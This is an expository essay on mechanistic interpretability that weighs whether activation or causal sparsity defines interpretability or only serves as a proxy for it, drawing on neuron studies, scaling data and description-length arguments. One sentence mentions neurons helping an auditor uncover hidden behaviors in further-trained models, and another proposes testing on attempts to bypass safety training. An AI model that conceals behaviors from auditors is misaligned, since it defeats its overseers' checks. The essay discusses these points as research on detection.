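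In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method defines "one job" causally, but the number of modes still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. It doesn't measure causal sparsity, because a neuron with one mode could have thousands of arrows.

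Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in plain language. With only a description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easy because knowing the general topic would often be enough. A harder test replaced the neuron's real activations with ones simulated token by token. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible simulation could in the test.

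The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence for a description than a fit to known examples, because it shows that the description works on new inputs. But all these descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

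*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) considers both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

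In this study, by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, since they can't do both at once. It also depends on the Jacobian lens (J-lens), the tool used to read the vectors, which averages derivatives over many token positions to find the words that a direction promotes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average, and they developed a version of the lens that mostly filters these out. Noise could make a second concept hard to detect or make one appear that isn't there.

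Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This makes neurons easier to interpret, because a reader doesn't have to relearn what the outputs mean for every layer.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. The individual neurons involved in recalling a fact can therefore be interpretable even when the recall is not causally sparse. StefanHex suspects that most memorization works by "computation in superposition", in which a layer computes more combinations of features than it has neurons. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to get "basketball", and it stores far more facts of this kind than it has neurons. If StefanHex is right, each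 neuron contributes to many facts, and a list of the neurons involved in one fact may not explain how they jointly select the answer.

The neurons are still useful for tasks that don't require a complete explanation of the model. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding neurons' vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had been trained further.

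### How many neurons a token needs

Ordinary language models aren't sparse by the simplest definition of activation sparsity, which counts a neuron as active whenever its output isn't zero. Their activation functions are smooth curves that almost never return exactly zero, so nearly every neuron is active. Researchers can instead measure how many neurons they can set to zero on each token before the predictions get noticeably worse.

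Tigges and colleagues measured how much the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, rises when most of its neurons are set to zero. Each MLP layer in a mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that runs on every token. The experiment kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, and set the rest to zero in every layer at once, leaving the shared expert intact. The loss rose by 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6 percent on average.

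Because so many neurons were set to zero at the same time, they couldn't have compensated for one another, as they might when an experimenter ablates them one at a time. The result is strong evidence that most weak activations matter little for ordinary predictions. But the test only counts the neurons in use, not the causal connections between them.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a sparsity constraint, since its router leaves most experts unused on each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, adds that the 7.8 percent figure excludes the shared expert. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the neurons in use. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12 percent, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8 percent.

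The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons appeared nearly as selective when K-means clusters took the place of the router's groups, which suggests that much of the effect comes from grouping similar tokens at all. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

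The results may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that explanations are most valuable where a model does something unexpected, and suggests testing Goodfire's results on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Weak activations might matter more on such inputs, but an average over ordinary text would hardly show this because it contains so few of them.

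### A small share of a very large number

inneratom-ai then asked how the result changes with size. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were ordinary dense models and six were mixtures of experts. For each one, it measured how many neurons per token the model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed per token rose in every family.

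| Family | Model sizes | Increase in parameters | Neurons per token | Increase in neurons per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

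The two trends are compatible because the total number of neurons grows so quickly. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest has about 1.33 million, 36 times as many. The share would have had to fall to about 1 percent for the number per token to stay at 14,000.

The rise in the number of neurons per token suggests that larger models represent more about each token, or spread the same information over more neurons, but the counts don't show which. If a larger model only replaced one neuron for cars with many neurons for particular kinds of car, a sentence about a Volvo would need only the Volvo neuron, and the number per token would stay about the same.

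The numbers depend on the test. Bushnaq has argued that the same change in output can reflect much more damage in a larger model. GPT-4 might still predict the most common tokens roughly right after losing 95 percent of its circuits, while the same damage to GPT-2 could change its output a lot. Allowing every model the same increase in loss may therefore understate how many neurons the largest models use. On the other hand, inneratom-ai ranked neurons by the strength of their activations. Strong activations can have little effect, so ranking neurons by their contribution to the output might well produce smaller sets.

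These results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, because that estimate isn't about how many neurons a token needs. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the estimate, and asked Goodfire's researchers to point out any mistakes in the published study. A day after publication, the post had no comments.

For someone who wants to read the network, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if every label were clear, reading the labels of 286,000 neurons at one second each would take about 79 hours and would explain only a single token. The reader would also have to follow the connections between neurons. Since the residual stream lets a neuron affect any later layer, 286,000 neurons could have up to 41 billion connections, compared with 98 million for 14,000 neurons.

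People usually want to know why a model gave one answer rather than another, and rarely need to explain everything it does on a token. Arora and colleagues' circuits show that a few hundred neurons can be enough to explain such a choice. The two findings are compatible because most of the neurons that help a model predict text in general may be irrelevant to whether it writes "is" or "are". inneratom-ai's study doesn't show whether circuits for such specific questions are also larger in larger models.

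Cammarata and Tigges also expect AI agents to do much of the reading, and an agent could read 286,000 descriptions quickly. But a person checking the agent's conclusion still needs a short explanation and a test showing that the neurons left out of the explanation don't change the answer.

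## Whether sparsity defines interpretability or only stands in for it

If sparsity defined interpretability, every sparse system would be understandable and every understandable system would be sparse, so one counterexample of either kind would refute the definition. A proxy only has to go together with interpretability often enough to be useful. Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with almost all weights at zero, write in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", which is why they also worked out three circuits by hand.

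### Counterexamples in both directions

People clearly understand Newton's law of gravitation. The force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The masses and the distance are never zero, and changing any one of them changes the force. If each variable counts as a unit, the law has neither activation sparsity nor causal sparsity.

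A dense graph can be understandable if its arrows follow a short rule, even when it has many variables. The Sun and the eight planets all attract one another, which makes 72 arrows between different bodies, the most there could be. A cluster of 1,000 stars has 999,000. Nobody could read that many arrows one at a time, but there is no need to, because the same formula gives the strength of each.

A defender of causal sparsity could choose variables that need fewer arrows. If each body contributes to a gravitational field and the field acts on each body, 18 arrows replace the 72. However, the field has a value at every point in space, so treating it as one variable only moves the complexity from the arrows into a node. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the general problem in *Evaluating Explanations*. It is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a complicated entity adds no more to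 the count than a simple one.

Opaque systems with sparse activations are easy to construct. Suppose a network reads one word at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000, and its designer divides the words at random among 1,000 units, 50 to each. Each word then activates exactly one unit. But a given unit might fire on "tax", "violet", "yesterday" and 47 other unrelated words, and the shortest description of it would be the list of those words.

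A network of 1,000 logic gates may be causally sparse but still hard to interpret. Suppose each gate reads two randomly chosen inputs or earlier gates and combines them with AND, OR or XOR, also chosen at random. The causal graph has 2,000 arrows, well under one percent of those possible, and each gate's rule is simple. But the simplest description of what a gate deep in the network responds to is probably all the wiring that leads to it.

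Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people cannot understand. If most of a network's units stood for such concepts, a researcher could trace every connection in a sparse graph without learning what the network was doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in neural networks, but they leave the arguments for later work. Real networks may well be easier to understand than random gates, but sparse wiring doesn't guarantee it.

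### How often sparse parts have a description

These counterexamples refute both definitions, but either kind of sparsity could still serve as a proxy for interpretability if trained networks rarely resemble them. The evidence for activation sparsity is encouraging. In the Sparse Transformer, where at most eight neurons per layer are active on a token, short descriptions predicted a neuron's behavior much better than in an equally wide dense model. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

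The most direct test for causal sparsity is Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. Restoring an ablated weight where its rule applies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo little. The score is the lower of the share of damage undone in the first case and 1 minus the share undone in the second, and the pass mark is 0.75. For example, shares of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.8. A rule that applied to a random 40 percent of tokens would have shares of about 0.4 and 0.6, so it would score only about 0.4. Since no rule may apply to more than half of all tokens, a random rule can't be expected to score above 0.5.

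In the sparse code model, 37 percent of the nonzero weights passed on the text that a language model had used to write the rules, compared with 12 percent in Pythia-70m. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a reliable pass across ten new slices of text, these figures fell to 15.0 and 0.4 percent. For the two models trained on stories, the pass rate fell from 21 to 9.6 percent in the one with sparse weights and from 13 to 1.5 percent in the one with dense weights. Most of the dense models' apparent successes were therefore due to chance. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but not the ranking of the four models.

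The dense story model has more weights with a reliable rule than the sparse one, although they make up a smaller share of its nonzero weights. About 98 percent of the sparse model's weights are zero, so it has about 20,000 nonzero weights per million. Some 1,900 of these have a reliable rule and 18,100 don't. In the dense model, about 15,000 weights per million have a reliable rule and 985,000 don't. The main advantage of the sparse model is therefore that it leaves far fewer weights unexplained.

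A failed test doesn't show that a weight has no describable role. Some weights fail because their effects are too small to measure well, and others because they need a richer kind of rule. One weight in the circuit for closing quotation marks scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use the preceding eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The rules are short programs that check tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". Some of the remaining weights may have no short description, but the test can't distinguish them from the others.

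A successful rule is also limited, because it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. It can still add detail to the description of a neuron. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. Another neuron, in the sparse story model, seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to such verbs, while others lower its activation on verbs of thought such as "believed".

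The evidence supports causal sparsity as a rough proxy for interpretability. The study compared few models, and the code model also limits how many units can be active. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* reduces connections in a different way, and its features were only about as interpretable as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

### Description length as an alternative

If sparsity is a proxy, the next question is what it stands in for. One answer is brevity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to judge a sparse autoencoder by its description length, the number of bits it takes to send someone a network's activations. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active, the dictionary has D features and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

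L₀(B + log₂ D) bits,

where log₂ D is the number of bits it takes to name one feature. A sparser code lowers L₀ but usually needs a larger dictionary, which raises log₂ D.

The table applies this to GPT-2, with B = 7. The last row is an extreme case in which every possible 128-token text has its own feature.

| Code | Active units | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
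| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they get that figure by multiplying B by log₂ D, while their formula adds the two. With the correction, the typical autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. Its code loses 7 percent of the variance, while the other two are exact, so the example is only weak evidence that moderate sparsity is best.

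An experiment with images of handwritten digits is more convincing. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Those with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while those with very few learned features that looked like whole digits from the data set. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share, which is surely how most people would describe a digit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that interpretability usually peaks at an intermediate level of sparsity. If sparsity defined interpretability, the sparsest code would always be the most interpretable.

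Minimizing description length can also discourage needless feature splitting. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature dictionary has fewer active features on average, because one is active instead of two when A and B occur together. But encoding which of its features are active doesn't always take fewer bits, even with the most efficient code for each feature.

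| A and B occur together on | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of inputs | 0.20 active, 0.94 bits | 0.19 active, 0.95 bits |
| 9 percent of inputs | 0.20 active, 0.94 bits | 0.11 active, 0.60 bits |

In the first row, A and B are independent, and using the two original features gives the shorter description length. In the second row, A and B nearly always occur together, so adding a feature for the combination saves bits.

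The same idea works for causal graphs. A chain of gates that computes the parity of ten bits can be described by naming each gate's two inputs and its type. With 5 bits for each input and 4 for the type, the nine gates take 126 bits, while a list of all 1,024 answers takes 1,024 bits. If coin tosses had determined the answers, almost certainly no description would be much shorter than the list. Unlike a count of arrows, description length therefore favors the chain when the answers follow a rule and the list when they don't.

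But people can't always use the shortest description. GPT-2 computes its activations from the text, so someone who already has the model needs only the text to reproduce them exactly. The text takes about 16 bits per token, far fewer than any code in the table, but it doesn't explain the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring "independent additivity", which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns the reader and can't be stated in terms of bits alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point with zip files, which are smaller than the original files but not obviously easier to understand.

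The formula also penalizes wide dictionaries only slightly. Going from 25,000 features to 34 million adds about 10 bits per active feature, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter code if it uses at most 43 active features where the smaller one uses 65. The formula leaves out the dictionary itself because the sender transmits it only once, and with enough data this adds a negligible number of bits per token. But for the smallest version of GPT-2, a dictionary of 34 million features would contain 26 billion numbers, about 200 times the model's parameter count. A fairer measure for human readers would count the whole dictionary, since they would have to learn it, and would penalize very wide dictionaries much more.

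### What a mechanistic explanation requires

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to give four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a causal chain from input to output without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. None of these conditions is about sparsity, and a dense network can have such an explanation. A list of active features doesn't meet the causal condition unless it also shows how the features affect one another.

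They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes small circuits that chose the right pronoun by the wrong rule. These circuits were behaviorally faithful only on the kind of prompt used to find them.

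These four conditions don't guarantee understanding, because a printout of all the weights, with instructions for multiplying them, would meet them all and be perfectly faithful. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a list of "virtues" for choosing between valid explanations, such as accuracy, simplicity and success on new data. They treat sparsity as parsimony, one of three measures of simplicity, along with description length and the length of the shortest program that can generate the explanation.

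Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

Sparse autoencoders can do badly on this measure. If a feature hardly affects the model's output, researchers can change its activation without making the explanation noticeably less accurate, so the feature is effectively a free parameter. They can also enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features whenever the fit is poor. They can't detect either problem by counting active features.

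On this account, the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. People start with different concepts, and someone who wants rough control of a model needs less detail than someone who must guarantee its safety. This is a serious objection to any definition based on the network alone, because the same sparse graph could be a good explanation for one purpose and inadequate for another. A defender of such a definition could reply that sparsity makes a network easier to explain for nearly any purpose, but that is again a claim that sparsity correlates with interpretability.

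Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to measure several virtues of an explanation at once. A researcher uses the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy and a proof that takes little computation. For the parity of ten bits, the simplest proof runs the network on all 1,024 inputs. Someone who understands that the network is a chain of nine gates can instead check each gate on its four possible inputs, 36 checks in total, and conclude that the whole chain is correct.

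This example also shows why causal sparsity often helps. The proof needs few checks because each gate has only two inputs. But it also relies on the facts that every gate computes XOR and that the XORs combine into parity, and counting arrows doesn't establish either fact. Nobody knows how to get useful bounds this way for much larger models, partly because superposition adds noise.

### Matching claims to evidence

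In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest asking what claims an experiment supports, whatever the network's structure. They distinguish three levels of causal evidence, illustrated here with a unit that might control whether a language model refuses a request.

| Evidence | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The unit's activation predicts refusals | People can detect refusal from the unit |
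| Interventional | Changing the unit changes how often the model refuses | The unit affects refusal on prompts like those tested |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt the model answered, a change to the unit would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt |

Even the third finding doesn't show how the unit behaves on other prompts, and none of the three shows that the unit is the model's only mechanism for refusing.

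Researchers measure activation sparsity by counting active units, so it is observational evidence. A sparse autoencoder with a low sparsity penalty and good reconstruction shows that a sparse description of the activations exists. It doesn't show that the features are the model's concepts because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, many other sparse descriptions may do equally well. Measuring causal sparsity by ablation provides stronger, interventional evidence, but the result still depends on the chosen units, replacement values and inputs.

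They compare the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two dictionaries can be equally sparse and differ only under an intervention that nobody has tried.

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are usually very hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for claims about individual units, because a network is deterministic and a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Their view is more plausible for claims about concepts such as honesty, because the researcher would first have to know which units represent honesty and what else those units represent.

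In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The result depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings. The word "interpretable" is at least as ambiguous, and a paper that reports only a sparsity score leaves unclear which meaning the score supports.

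Neel Nanda and coauthors take a more pragmatic view. They recommend judging methods by whether they succeed on practical test tasks, without requiring proof that a method has found the model's true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. They cite detectors built from sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed. Their reply is persuasive where safety depends on the result, but a method that usually works may be enough for exploring an unfamiliar model.

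### The case for a working definition

A working definition needs to give researchers something they can measure and improve, even if it has some counterexamples. Sparsity does this better than the alternatives because a penalty on activations or a limit on nonzero weights fits into ordinary training. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that human ratings are slow to collect and that training can't optimize them directly. Their method uses description length only to choose among already trained autoencoders, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

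Sparsity also helps researchers choose among descriptions that are otherwise equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that one can usually rotate the features of a dense code without making the reconstruction worse. If most examples activate only one feature, most rotations would make several features active, so preferring sparsity singles out the original features. This doesn't prove that the network uses them, but without a preference like this, a researcher would have no reason to examine one set of directions before another.

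Causal sparsity has a further advantage when it comes from zero weights. In a summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao emphasizes that the circuits are global rather than specific to one input. A person can inspect such a circuit and, if they disagree with its description, test that description on a new input.

The counterexamples also matter less in practice than in principle. Nobody trains a network to assign words to units at random, and the sparse models tested so far do have more describable parts than comparable dense ones. Sparsity can therefore be evidence of interpretability without defining it, just as a doctor can use a high temperature as a sign of infection even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes.

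Training optimizes the sparsity measure itself, and optimizing a proxy often makes it less reliable. A sparsity penalty can produce features such as "begins with S, except in *short*", or the animal features in the thought experiment about a network that draws from fifty attributes. Researchers can therefore use sparsity to train a model or an autoencoder, but they need a different test of whether they understand the result.
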